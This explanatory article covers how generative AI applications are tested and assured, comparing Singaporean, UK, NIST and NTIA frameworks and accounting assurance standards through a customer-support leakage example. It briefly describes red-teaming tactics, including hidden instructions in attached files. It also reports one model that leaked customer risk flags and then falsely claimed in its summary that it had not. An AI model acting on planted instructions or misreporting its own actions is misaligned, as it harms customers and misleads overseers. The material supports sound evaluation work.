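# Testing and assurance of generative AI: how assurance differs from a one-off evaluation

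## Generative AI systems and how they are tested

Testing and assurance of generative AI involves measuring how such systems behave and giving other people good grounds to trust the results. Generative AI models produce text, images or other media. The most widely used kind is the large language model (LLM), which writes text. Generative AI models learn patterns from their training data and generate new material that resembles it, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*. The framework, which Singapore issued in 2024, treats testing and assurance as a subject of its own.

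A software company might build an assistant that drafts replies to customer support tickets and sell it to an online retailer. When a customer writes in about a late parcel, the assistant looks up the order, finds similar past tickets and writes a draft, which an employee of the retailer reads and sends. The past tickets contain other customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and sometimes passwords. The assistant could include some of these details in a reply to a different customer, and an employee who gets through hundreds of drafts a day may not notice.

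### The model and the application

For the LLM inside its assistant, the software company rents access to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained and that thousands of unrelated products may share. The retailer buys an application, which is the model plus everything the software company has put around it. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists the usual parts. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions, such as a rule against revealing personal data. Retrieval fetches relevant documents, here the past tickets, and adds them to the model's input before it writes. An input filter screens what comes in, and an output filter screens what goes out. Many applications also have tools, which are functions the model can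 call to query a database or send an email.

Any of these parts can cause or prevent a leak. IMDA gives an illustrative example in which a bank's assistant is asked for a client's home address. When the system prompt only tells the model to help employees with their queries, it supplies the address. When a few added lines restrict it to transaction histories and rule out private contact details, the same model declines. The guide also describes a real case in which retrieval made the answers of a manufacturer's internal chatbot more relevant but also gave it more information that it could leak.

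So a good safety score for the foundation model is only weak evidence that the support assistant is safe, because the model's developer never saw the retailer's tickets or the software company's system prompt. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, AI Verify Foundation's report on a pilot that paired companies with specialist testing firms, notes that most work on AI testing concerns foundation models, even though applications can fail at more points.

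Testers can treat the application as a sealed box and judge only its output, which IMDA calls output testing. They can also test its parts, for example by removing the system prompt, running the same tickets again and comparing the leaks. Testing the parts catches faults that the output doesn't show. For example, a draft may be correct and harmless even though the application retrieved another customer's file while producing it.

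### Why the same ticket can produce different drafts

An LLM writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token it could write next, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*.

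Suppose the model is drafting a reply at temperature 1 and reaches a point where it gives probability 0.98 to a token that begins the retailer's own phone number and 0.02 to a token that begins a number from an old ticket. About one draft in fifty will give the wrong number, and nothing in the ticket shows which one. Halving the temperature squares the odds of the correct number, from 49:1 to 2,401:1, which makes the error rare but still possible.

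Models often give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, where they should always choose the likeliest token. *GYROval* (2026) reports a trial in which the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one request 1,000 times to a large open model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. According to the company, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, this happens because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size varies with the load. Batch size slightly alters the arithmetic, which can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost tied. Special code that removes this effect made all 1,000 answers identical, but such code slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of about 34%, against 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's own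 version.

Forcing identical answers would not help the retailer much, because customers rarely send identical tickets. According to *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025), a small change in wording, spelling or even spacing can change a response dramatically. The guide adds that responses vary more when an application chains several model calls or draws on data that changes, such as a store of past tickets that is updated daily. If the product runs at a temperature above zero, testing it at zero also measures a different configuration from the one customers use.

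A test of the assistant therefore gives a rate. A single leaked phone number proves that the assistant can leak, but clean drafts, however many, only put a probable upper limit on how often it does. If 100 independent drafts contain no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), or up to 30 leaks a day for a retailer with 1,000 tickets a day. Finding rare failures requires very large tests. To have probability *c* of seeing at least one failure that occurs at rate *p*, a tester needs about ln(1 − *c*)/ln(1 − *p*) independent trials. IMDA suggests roughly 10,000 prompts to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but this looks too low. By the formula, 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000.

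The rate alone can also mislead. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study in which researchers ran every task five times on 14 leading models. It points out that two systems with the same overall accuracy can fail differently, one always on the same tasks and the other on different tasks each time. If the assistant leaks whenever a ticket contains an account number, the software company can find the pattern and fix it. A leak that can happen on any ticket, once in fifty drafts, is much harder to deal with, and the company cannot tell the two apart from a single run through the test set.

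### Benchmarking and red teaming

IMDA compares a benchmark to an exam, with a fixed set of questions, a marking scheme (the metric) and a marker (the evaluator), which may be a simple program, another LLM or a person. For the support assistant, a tester might write 200 tickets and fill the store of past tickets with invented customers whose phone numbers exist nowhere else. The assistant answers every ticket ten times, and a program searches the 2,000 drafts for the planted numbers. The leakage rate is the share of drafts that contain one. What counts as a leak depends on the data an application can reach, so IMDA recommends no ready-made benchmark for leakage, and the tester has to build most of the test from scratch. The tester also needs to include some ordinary requests that the assistant ought to fulfil, because an assistant that refused everything would have a leakage rate of zero.

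The nearest published test to this case is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), from the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes. It gave three models 12 office and customer service tasks, ten times each, with working databases, files and email, and no attacker. In one task, the model had to solve a technical problem using past tickets, some of which contained private access tokens, and pass the case to an engineer without including the tokens. In another, a pushy customer whose laptop was late asked who the supplier was and what it charged, which the model was supposed to keep private. The share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe ranged from 15.0% to 58.3%, depending on the model, the group of tasks and the institute. In the Singaporean runs of the laptop task, two of the three models met every criterion for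 correctness, but none of their runs was fully safe.

Marking such runs from the model's closing summary alone can miss failures. In a refund task, one model wrote in its reasoning that the customer's internal risk flags must stay internal, then listed the flags in a message to the customer and stated in its summary that it had not revealed them. The institutes used another LLM to mark the runs by examining the model's messages and actions, and checked a tenth of the runs by hand. The human reviewers agreed with the LLM marker on 95.6% of criteria in the Korean runs and 99.3% in the Singaporean ones.

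In red teaming, testers probe the system and adapt their approach to its responses instead of following a fixed set of questions. Someone red teaming the support assistant might pose as a store manager who urgently needs a customer's number and, if refused, try a different story or another language. They might also hide an instruction in an attached file, hoping the model will obey it as if it came from the software company. Part of this work can be automated. When the firm Prism Eval tested Changi Airport's customer chatbot, its tool generated hostile prompts, had an LLM score the chatbot's replies and used the scores to refine the next attempt.

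Red teaming finds weaknesses that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. Testers of the manufacturer's chatbot mentioned earlier, for instance, found that safeguards which held in English failed in Chinese. But a red team's success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary customers will run into trouble, because red teamers look for prompts that make the system fail. Definitions of red teaming also vary. The AI Verify Foundation framework describes a red team as an adversarial user out to "break" the model, while IMDA's later guide also includes harmless probing with confusing or unclear requests. If a vendor says it has red teamed its product, a buyer should ask which kind of testing it did.

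Neither method is mature. According to the 2024 framework, both fell far short of a robust assessment. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" in 2026.

### Who tests, and who has to believe the result

Four parties matter in the support case. The developer trains the foundation model. The deployer, here the software company, builds the application and offers it to others. Separate firms can do the building and the offering, but the Singapore framework uses one word for both. The tester runs the tests. The relying party acts on the conclusion and may be the retailer deciding whether to buy, a data protection regulator, an insurer, or the software company's own board.

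The software company does first-party testing when it tests its own assistant, as does a model developer when it tests its own model. The retailer does second-party testing if it tests the assistant before signing the contract. Third-party testing is done by a body independent of both. For example, the AI Verify Foundation pilot brought in 16 specialist firms to test the applications of 17 deployers. Governments also do some third-party testing. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which public institutes from several countries tested models for leaks of sensitive information and for fraud in nine languages.

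A retailer may have good reason not to accept the software company's own figures, even if it thinks the company is honest. Whoever runs a test chooses the tickets, the number of repetitions, the marker and the pass mark, and each choice affects the result. There is no universal pass mark. IMDA leaves it to each organisation and advises setting it before the test so that nobody adjusts it to fit the results, but an outsider usually can't see whether that happened. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses a default of 95% safe responses. That might be acceptable if an unsafe response is only embarrassing, but it would be alarmingly low if an unsafe response gives out someone's phone number.

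Scores for the underlying model may also be inflated. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that a model may do better on test questions that were in its training data than on new ones. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk, and NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen before, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The retailer could avoid some of these difficulties by running its own tests on the assistant, but few retailers have the skills, and if the product has fifty customers, all fifty would be repeating the same work. A regulator with hundreds of products to watch would find it even harder to test each one.

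Using an outside tester removes the motive to flatter the product but does not make the measurement sound. Under the Singapore framework, outside testers are expected to use the same benchmarks as developers in the near term. The two institutes that ran the leakage study had no product to sell and shared the scenarios, models and marking criteria, but each built its own test environment. Baek and colleagues report that, on the same six tasks, the same model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's environment and 35.0% in Korea's. A retailer that saw only one of these figures could not have known how much the test environment had affected it.

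Suppose an independent tester reports leaks in 2 of 2,000 drafts. This result measures one version of the assistant, on one set of tickets, in one test environment. The retailer needs assurance, the usual name for a conclusion it can act on without redoing the work. It also needs to know whether that conclusion will still hold next month, after the software company has rewritten the system prompt and the developer has replaced the model. A single test might support a firm conclusion that soon goes out of date. Running the test every night doesn't necessarily provide assurance either, because it may produce only numbers that nobody has vouched for.

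## How governance frameworks define testing and assurance

Several governments have tried to define the service that the retailer needs, but they disagree about how evaluation relates to assurance and whether a company can assure its own product. Singapore distinguishes most clearly between a company's own tests and an outsider's.

AI Verify Foundation and IMDA released a draft of the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI for comment on 16 January 2024 and the final text on 30 May. It extends an older Singaporean framework for AI that makes predictions, and it consists of suggestions, grouped into nine "dimensions":

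1. Accountability: how model developers, application deployers and cloud providers share responsibility towards users.
2. Data: the quality of training data, and the use of personal or copyrighted material in it.
3. Trusted development and deployment: the safety measures companies take, the tests they run and what they disclose.
4. Incident reporting: how companies learn about failures, report them and fix them.
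5. Testing and assurance: tests by third parties, and common standards for those tests.
6. Security: attacks aimed at the models themselves.
7. Content provenance: ways to show where content came from, such as digital watermarks.
8. Safety and alignment research: work on risks that current methods don't fully address.
9. AI for public good: wider access to AI, better public services and training for workers.

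### How to test, and who tests

The chapter on testing and assurance formally defines neither term. It starts by comparing AI with finance and healthcare, where outsiders already check what organisations report about themselves. AI Verify Foundation wants AI testing to borrow from established audit practice. Companies usually undergo audits to show that they comply with regulations, but more now also use external audits to win users' trust. As an example from AI, the chapter cites voluntary commitments to the White House in which several AI companies promised external red teaming of their models.

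The chapter then divides the subject into two questions. "How to test" covers the method, which should give reliable and consistent results, and the scope, meaning the properties an outsider should examine to complement the company's internal tests. For scope, the chapter suggests starting with robustness (roughly, whether a system copes with unusual or hostile input) and fairness, and possibly adding reproducibility and data governance. An outside tester who examined only robustness and fairness might never check whether the support assistant leaks phone numbers in ordinary use.

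Standardisation is supposed to come in stages. At first, outsiders run the same benchmarks as developers. Governments and industry then agree on common benchmarks and methods, helped by shared software tools. Once an area of testing is mature, international standards bodies such as ISO/IEC and IEEE can write the methods into formal standards.

"Who tests" is mainly about independence, which the foundation considers key to objective results. It wants industry bodies and governments to build a pool of qualified testers and eventually an accreditation system, in which a recognised body confirms that a tester is competent and impartial.

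AI testing is only partly comparable to financial auditing. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against written accounting rules, normally every year. AI testers don't yet have equivalent rules, which is why the foundation asks for standards. They also have no equivalent annual schedule. The chapter sets no interval for repeating a test and names no event, such as a new model, that should prompt a repeat.

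### Where developers' tests and incidents belong

Companies' tests of their own systems fall under the dimension of trusted development and deployment, in which developers and deployers follow good safety practice, evaluate their systems through benchmarking and red teaming, and publish an overview of the results on a label similar to a food label. The label would also state the system's intended use, known risks and safeguards. The foundation found that most evaluation by companies in 2024 focused more on performance than on safety, and that companies often tailored tests to one model, which made models hard to compare.

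Incident reporting covers failures after launch. The foundation borrows from software security, where a company typically has 90 days to fix a weakness reported by an outside researcher. It also recommends ongoing monitoring, so that companies notice malfunctions before their users do, and formal reports of severe incidents, although what counts as severe must first be defined.

The support assistant could fall under all three dimensions within a few months. In December, the software company tests 2,000 drafts and puts the leakage rate on its label (trusted development and deployment). In January, an outside firm repeats the test (testing and assurance). In March, a customer receives a stranger's phone number (incident reporting).

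Under this scheme, the December test is not assurance, however well the company ran it, but the January test might count even if it used the same tickets. Outsiders who reuse a developer's benchmark can expose a company that misreported its results or published only the best of several runs, but they can't find problems the benchmark doesn't cover. If none of the 200 tickets includes a password, neither test will reveal that the assistant leaks passwords.

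Under this division, the January report also has no expiry date. The company is responsible for monitoring, which falls under a different dimension, and nothing in the testing chapter calls for the outside firm to test again after the leak in March. The foundation asks readers to consider the nine dimensions together, so the retailer could, on its own initiative, write a retest into its contract.

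The foundation's wording is looser in the text than in the chapter headings. In the part about developers, it suggests a baseline set of required safety tests "to provide additional assurance" but doesn't say that an outsider has to run them.

### Three ways to relate evaluation and assurance

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance much more broadly, as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Evaluation is therefore one step within assurance. Measuring means gathering data on how the system works, and evaluating means assessing its risks and effects, for instance against a benchmark in an agreed standard. Communication can be anything from an internal dashboard to a public certificate. For the support assistant, counting the leaks in 2,000 drafts would be measurement, deciding whether two leaks are too many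 would be evaluation, and telling the retailer would be communication.

Some of the techniques in the UK guide involve no testing. In one example, an online education company is considering using AI to personalise its videos. Staff discuss the risks in workshops and fill in questionnaires, and the company's internal auditors assess the answers and write an internal report. The UK government counts this as assurance, but it would not fit Singapore's testing and assurance dimension because no third party takes part and nobody tests a system.

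NIST uses a four-part term, "test, evaluation, verification and validation", or TEVV. The term runs through NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide that the agency is now revising. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline meant to grow into an international standard, sets out how the four words fit together:

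- Evaluation is the general term. It means determining whether, or how far, something meets a documented set of criteria, using a documented method.
- Verification is an evaluation that checks a product against its specification.
- Validation is an evaluation that checks whether a product suits its intended use.
- Testing is one method of evaluation. It measures a property by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure.

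If the specification forbids the assistant from giving one customer's phone number to another, the test with planted numbers would help verify that it complies. The assistant could pass that test and still fail validation, for example if it only handles late parcels well and most of the retailer's customers write about refunds. NIST notes that validation requires knowledge of the use case and the organisation's needs. The foundation model's developer therefore can't validate the assistant for a retailer it knows nothing about.

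So evaluation is a single step in the British scheme but the umbrella term in NIST's, and none of NIST's four definitions mentions assurance. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another agency of the US Department of Commerce, treats assurance as one purpose an evaluation can have. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), a chapter in NTIA's March 2024 report on AI accountability, gives three uses for an evaluation: to improve a company's internal processes, to give outsiders assurance that a system is trustworthy, and to check claims of trustworthiness. The same leakage test might serve any of them.

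NTIA also separates evaluations by where their criteria come from. In claim validation, the evaluator checks whether a system performs as its maker claims. The answer is often yes or no. US consumer protection law provides remedies against false claims. Other evaluations use criteria that don't depend on the maker's claims. The difference can be large for a buyer, because if the software company claims only that its output filter blocks phone numbers in the standard national format, an evaluator might truthfully confirm the claim while the assistant leaks addresses, passwords and numbers with unusual spacing.

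NTIA's claim validation is closer to verification in the ordinary sense of checking whether a specific claim is true, and is not validation in NIST's sense. NIST uses "verification" more narrowly, to mean checking that a product meets its specification. NIST has not settled its own vocabulary, however. In August 2026, it still listed the proposed standard as a draft outline. The same month, it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for designing assessments, and invited comments on the definitions of all four terms.

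### Whether assurance is possible without standards

The UK government says that agreed standards allow people to trust an assurance provider's conclusions, and that without them "we have advice, not assurance". NTIA expects that evaluations may be needed before standards are available. It argues that until then, evaluators will have to earn trust through their own criteria and methods.

This disagreement matters for the support assistant because the tester has to build most of a leakage test from scratch. Under a strict reading of the British rule, even a careful report on leakage would count only as advice. NTIA would accept it as assurance if the tester's criteria and methods were trustworthy.

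The UK government doesn't apply its rule strictly. One of its examples of assurance is an impact assessment that measures a system against a proprietary framework. NTIA's position fits the present state of AI testing better, but the retailer would have to judge whether the tester's criteria make sense, which is much of the work it hoped to avoid. It would also struggle to compare two products whose testers used different criteria.

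A common format for reports would help somewhat. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, told NTIA that every report should state the criteria, the level of assurance, the limitations and who was responsible for what. NTIA also favours methods that a second evaluator can replicate, though it warns that trade secrets may make replication difficult.

Standards may be unable to cover some properties of an LLM. The UK guide includes formal verification, which often uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a requirement. Its example is a bank checking an AI model that helps to assess mortgage applications. NIST considers formal verification generally unachievable for large models, and adds that nobody can state certain requirements precisely enough to verify them. Even good assurance for an LLM application will therefore usually depend on a statistical result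 such as the leakage rate.

### Who provides assurance, and for whom

In Singapore's chapter, third parties do the testing and the main audience is the product's users. The UK government accepts assurance from a company's own staff as well as from outside providers, and the audience includes internal teams, regulators, customers and frontline workers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) kept this broad scope but stressed the role of third parties in independent verification.

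*Audience* (2023), a chapter of NIST's risk management framework, recommends as best practice that the people who verify and validate a model should not be the people who build or use it. Two teams in the same company could meet this recommendation, so it does not call for an outside assessor. The chapter is mainly for people who design, deploy, evaluate and use AI systems and manage their risks. It treats the public and affected communities mostly as people who inform that work. The 2025 outline adds that test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) may also help others decide whether a product will meet their requirements.

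NTIA supports both internal and independent evaluations. According to *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), a company's own assessments help it find risks and give independent evaluators something to examine. For the riskiest systems, independent evaluation may be necessary. To combine the two, the accounting firm PwC suggested to NTIA that a company's management first state that a system complies with a given standard, and that a third party then provide assurance on that statement.

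The definition of a third party is disputed. In a joint proposal that NTIA cites, the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC describe audits by contracted vendors as "second-party". Under that definition, an outside firm hired by the software company would not be a third party. The groups argued that relying mainly on internal and contracted audits tends to strengthen the industry's leaders and weaken regulators.

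NTIA takes the comparison with finance further than Singapore does. A payroll processor gives its clients audited reports on its controls, which the clients rely on in their own financial reporting. NTIA would like each company in an AI supply chain to account for its own part in a similar way. The developer of a foundation model would give a software company a report on the model, and the software company would use that report in preparing its own for a retailer.

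This would save a lot of repeated work, but an AI product is harder to judge from its parts than a payroll is. NIST says the behaviour of the whole is hard to predict from its components, so someone would still have to test the complete assistant.

### How often

None of the four sources specifies how often to repeat an evaluation. NIST comes closest to explaining why repetition is needed. According to its risk management framework, a risk measured early in a system's life may look different later, and laboratory results may not hold in real use. The 2025 outline describes evaluation results as generally "time-bound", especially for AI, because a system's surroundings change, as do some systems themselves. NIST therefore treats TEVV as a regular process throughout a system's life, which lets a company correct course during development and manage risks that emerge after launch.

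NTIA found strong support for ongoing evaluation among respondents to its consultation. The UK government also wants assurance throughout a system's life, but its guide is less consistent about when to carry out conformity assessment, which determines whether a product meets specified requirements. In one place, the guide says this happens before a product goes on the market. In a later example, a certification body assesses a technology company's products at the start and then "on an ongoing basis". The body also sets requirements for how the company runs its management system, so that customers can expect later products to meet the standard too. The guide doesn't suggest how long the certificate should remain valid.

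| | What it covers | For whom | By whom | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify Foundation | AI models and applications, mainly through tests | Users | Third parties | No interval |
| UK government | Trustworthiness of AI systems, including data, models and governance | Internal teams, regulators, customers, frontline users | In-house teams or third parties | Throughout the system's life |
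| NIST | Whether a system meets its specification and suits its use | Mainly organisations managing their own AI risks | People separate from the model's builders and users | Regularly |
| NTIA | A system's performance and effects, and the processes behind it | Outside stakeholders, and the company itself | Internal and independent evaluators | Ongoing, from design to deployment |

"Regularly" in NIST's row refers to the evaluations themselves, and outsiders may never see the results.

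### Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents

An AI agent plans and takes actions over several steps with some independence. The support assistant would become an agent if the software company let it send replies and issue refunds by itself. Singapore launched a separate framework for agents at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. It builds on the 2020 edition of the framework for predictive AI, according to the announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

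IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), revised in May and June, has four dimensions: limiting risks in advance, keeping humans accountable, applying technical controls and processes, and helping users act responsibly. Testing is part of the technical controls, and the organisation that deploys the agent is responsible for it. The framework has no dimension for third-party testing and assurance. Before launch, the organisation should repeatedly test the agent's whole sequence of actions, as well as its final output, in realistic conditions. After launch, it should monitor the agent continuously and audit it regularly.

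Here "audit" can mean as little as a periodic internal check. Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The agent resolves simple, reversible requests such as password resets, about 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a designated reviewer audits a selection of its actions biweekly. The 2024 framework gives no such concrete interval. But the review is for catching errors inside Dayos, and the case study mentions no outsider who relies on it.

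Outside testers appear only in examples. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited for data leaks. Knovel used seven user accounts and four areas of company data, and had users with restricted access ask increasingly indirect questions about areas closed to them. For example, a user cleared only for property data asked about a hotel's quarterly revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. This is third-party testing much as the 2024 framework describes it, but IMDA doesn't recommend that every deployer hire an outside tester.

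The agentic framework therefore leaves the 2024 meaning of testing and assurance unchanged. The 2024 text describes outside testing without a schedule, while the 2026 text gives a schedule for testing that a company can do alone. A deployer could combine them by bringing its outside tester back at set intervals or after major changes, though neither text contains this recommendation. For organisations that buy agents from a vendor, IMDA recommends disclosures and clear contract terms, including on performance guarantees. If these fall short, the buyer should consider another product or restrict what the agent can access. The retailer would still rely heavily on what the software company tells it.

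IMDA also advises deployers to decide in advance which changes call for a new review, including model updates, altered tools, a drop in performance and new legal requirements. The depth of the review should depend on the risk. A model update may need a full governance review, while "prompt refinements" are IMDA's example of a minor change that may need only a light one. That example is questionable because, in IMDA's own starter kit, a few extra lines in the system prompt determined whether a bank's assistant gave out a client's home address. If the software company treated every prompt edit as minor, an edit could invalidate the result of a leakage test without anyone rerunning the test.

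## How assurance differs from evaluation

A leakage test measures how often the retailer's support assistant leaked in 2,000 drafts. The retailer also needs to know who takes responsibility for that figure, exactly what they conclude from it and how thoroughly they checked. Accountants wrote rules for such conclusions long before generative AI, and AI researchers have begun to adapt them.

### Evaluation, verification, assessment, audit and assurance

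Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose outside audits of companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. Their definitions also work for smaller products:

- Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI model or system, or of the organisation running it. Counting the leaks in 2,000 drafts is an evaluation.
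- Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. If the software company claims that its output filter was on during the test, a tester might verify this from the logs.
- Assessment covers evaluation, verification or both. It can be informal and can draw on public information alone.
- An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims. Its purpose is to provide assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards.
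- Assurance is a conclusion, based on evidence and stated criteria, that gives people outside the organisation justified confidence in a claim. The glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* has no entry for assurance itself, only for the level of assurance, which is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusions deserve.

Audits are a small subset of assessments. An audit must reach a conclusion and may use many evaluations as evidence, whereas an evaluation can end with a number. Verification has a wider meaning here than in NIST's vocabulary.

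The international standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines the vocabulary of conformity assessment. It separates determination, which includes testing and inspection, from attestation, which is the issuing of a statement that a product meets the requirements. Between the two, somebody has to review the test results and make a decision. The statement is called a declaration if the maker issues it and certification if a third party does. Accreditation is a similar third-party statement about a testing or certification body.

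In these terms, the leakage test is determination, and assurance is closest to attestation. The main difference is that accountants also state how much confidence their conclusion deserves. The two traditions overlap but have not fully merged. An ISO working group drew on the accountants' rules when it wrote a standard for checking greenhouse gas statements. According to a question submitted to the group, however, two ISO standards define "level of assurance" differently, so a buyer needs to know which standard a report follows to interpret the phrase.

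### The elements of an assurance engagement

The accountants' rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). They cover assurance on anything except historical financial information, such as a sustainability report or a company's compliance with a law. A national edition, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), has the same core definitions. The standard predates today's generative AI, but some AI auditors use it, including BABL AI, whose founder wrote *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* (Brown, 2026).

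Suppose the software company tests its assistant in December and states that version 4 leaked a planted phone number in 2 of 2,000 drafts. In January, the company hires an audit firm to report on that statement for the retailer.

The *responsible party* is accountable for what is being examined. Here that is the software company, even though another company trained the model. The software company also did the measuring and hired the auditor. IAASB treats these as separate roles that one organisation may combine. Whoever does the measuring must have a reasonable basis for the result, and an auditor's report can't substitute for that basis, so the software company can't run a careless test and leave the auditor to find the mistakes.

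The *practitioner* is the person or firm that reaches the conclusion. Practitioners must be independent, trained in assurance work and familiar enough with the subject to take responsibility for their conclusions. They need not be accountants if they follow equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. An accounting firm could bring in red teamers as experts, but it would remain solely responsible for the conclusion. The IAASB's amended standards on using external experts apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2026).

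In this example, the practitioner checks somebody else's measurement, which accountants call an attestation engagement. ISO uses "attestation" to mean something different. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring. IAASB wrote its detailed requirements for attestation engagements and lets practitioners adapt them for direct ones. AI testers may have to adapt them a lot, because they often run the tests themselves, as the specialist firms in AI Verify Foundation's pilot did.

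The *relying party*, or "intended user" in the standard, is whoever the practitioner expects to use the report. If the practitioner can't identify every reader, they can limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant common interests. If the software company has fifty customers, the report might address all of them as a group. Users can also help set the requirements. For example, the retailer might ask the auditor to cover passwords as well as phone numbers.

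The *subject matter* has two parts. The underlying subject matter here is how the assistant handles personal data, and the subject matter information is the reported measurement of it, "2 of 2,000". In an attestation engagement, the practitioner concludes whether that information is free from material misstatement, meaning any error or omission large enough to matter to the users. The practitioner could therefore give a clean conclusion on a terrible result, for example if the assistant had leaked personal data in 900 drafts and the company had reported that figure. A retailer that sees only the words "independently assured" might not realise this.

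*Criteria* are the benchmarks for the measurement. IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the users must have access to them. Reliable criteria let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Vague expectations such as "the assistant protects privacy" don't qualify. "No draft contains a phone number belonging to anyone but the customer or the retailer" is much better, although it may not be complete if the retailer also cares about addresses. The choice of criteria affects the result. In the standard's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolves, and another by repeat purchases within three months.

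*Evidence* must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. The auditor of the leakage statement might examine the logs, rerun some of the tickets, recount the leaks and check that the tested version was the one on sale. The auditor must weigh evidence for and against the statement, and must ask the company to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant. The auditor also decides which checks to make. If the retailer and the software company instead agree on a list of checks and hire a firm to carry them out and report the findings, this is an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, which the IAASB does not class as assurance. Many outside AI tests may be closer to this than to assurance. For example, a firm might run a specified set of 200 tickets and report the number of leaks, leaving the reader to decide what the result means.

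Finally, assurance requires a *written conclusion*. The signed and dated report names the criteria, the level of assurance and any significant limitations, and summarises the work. A badge on a website is acceptable only if the written report is also readily available, for instance through a link.

The report's date matters a great deal for software because the practitioner has no duty to carry out further checks on the subject matter information after it. The practitioner must respond to facts discovered later only if they might have changed the report had they been known at the time. Suppose the report is dated January and a customer receives a stranger's number in March. If the practitioner learns that the company had hidden several leaks in December, the practitioner must act. If the company caused the leak by rewriting the system prompt in February, the report was correct and the practitioner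 has no further duty to the retailer under the standard.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The IAASB defines engagement risk as the chance that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces this risk to an acceptably low level. The risk is higher in a limited assurance engagement, but the work must still raise users' confidence by a clearly more than trivial amount.

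To give limited assurance on the leakage statement, an auditor might interview the engineers, read the test plan, look for odd patterns in the results and recount a small sample. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also have to understand the company's controls over the test, such as a rule that nobody may delete a failed run, and confirm that they exist rather than rely only on what the staff say. If the auditor's conclusion depended on that rule, they would have to test whether it worked.

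The wording of the conclusion shows whether the engagement gave reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance takes a positive form: "In our opinion, the company's statement about leakage is fairly stated in all material respects." Limited assurance takes a negative form: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially wrong." This means only that the auditor found no serious problem in a narrower search. The auditor must also warn readers in the report that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

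Two limited assurance reports can provide very different levels of assurance, from just above trivial to just below reasonable. Readers therefore need the summary of the work, which is normally more detailed than in a reasonable assurance report. A practitioner who can't find enough evidence for reasonable assurance can't switch to limited assurance for that reason, but can qualify the conclusion ("except for" some matter), decline to give one, or withdraw from the engagement. If the information is seriously and pervasively wrong, the practitioner gives an adverse conclusion at either level.

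AI evaluators often write that they "found no evidence" of some danger, which sounds like limited assurance but may be based on much less work. A practitioner giving limited assurance must plan enough work to make the conclusion meaningful and investigate further if something suggests a material misstatement. Somebody who tried twenty tickets in an afternoon could honestly report finding no leaks without meeting either requirement.

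The IAASB says that neither level of assurance can ordinarily be quantified and leaves both to professional judgement. This differs from the 95% confidence attached to a leakage rate, which allows only for chance in the sample. If the company had tested the wrong version or deleted the worst drafts, the confidence level would still be 95%, but an auditor ought to notice the problem.

Reasonable assurance is not certainty either. Auditors examine samples, controls can fail, and most evidence is persuasive without being conclusive.

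### The four AI Assurance Levels

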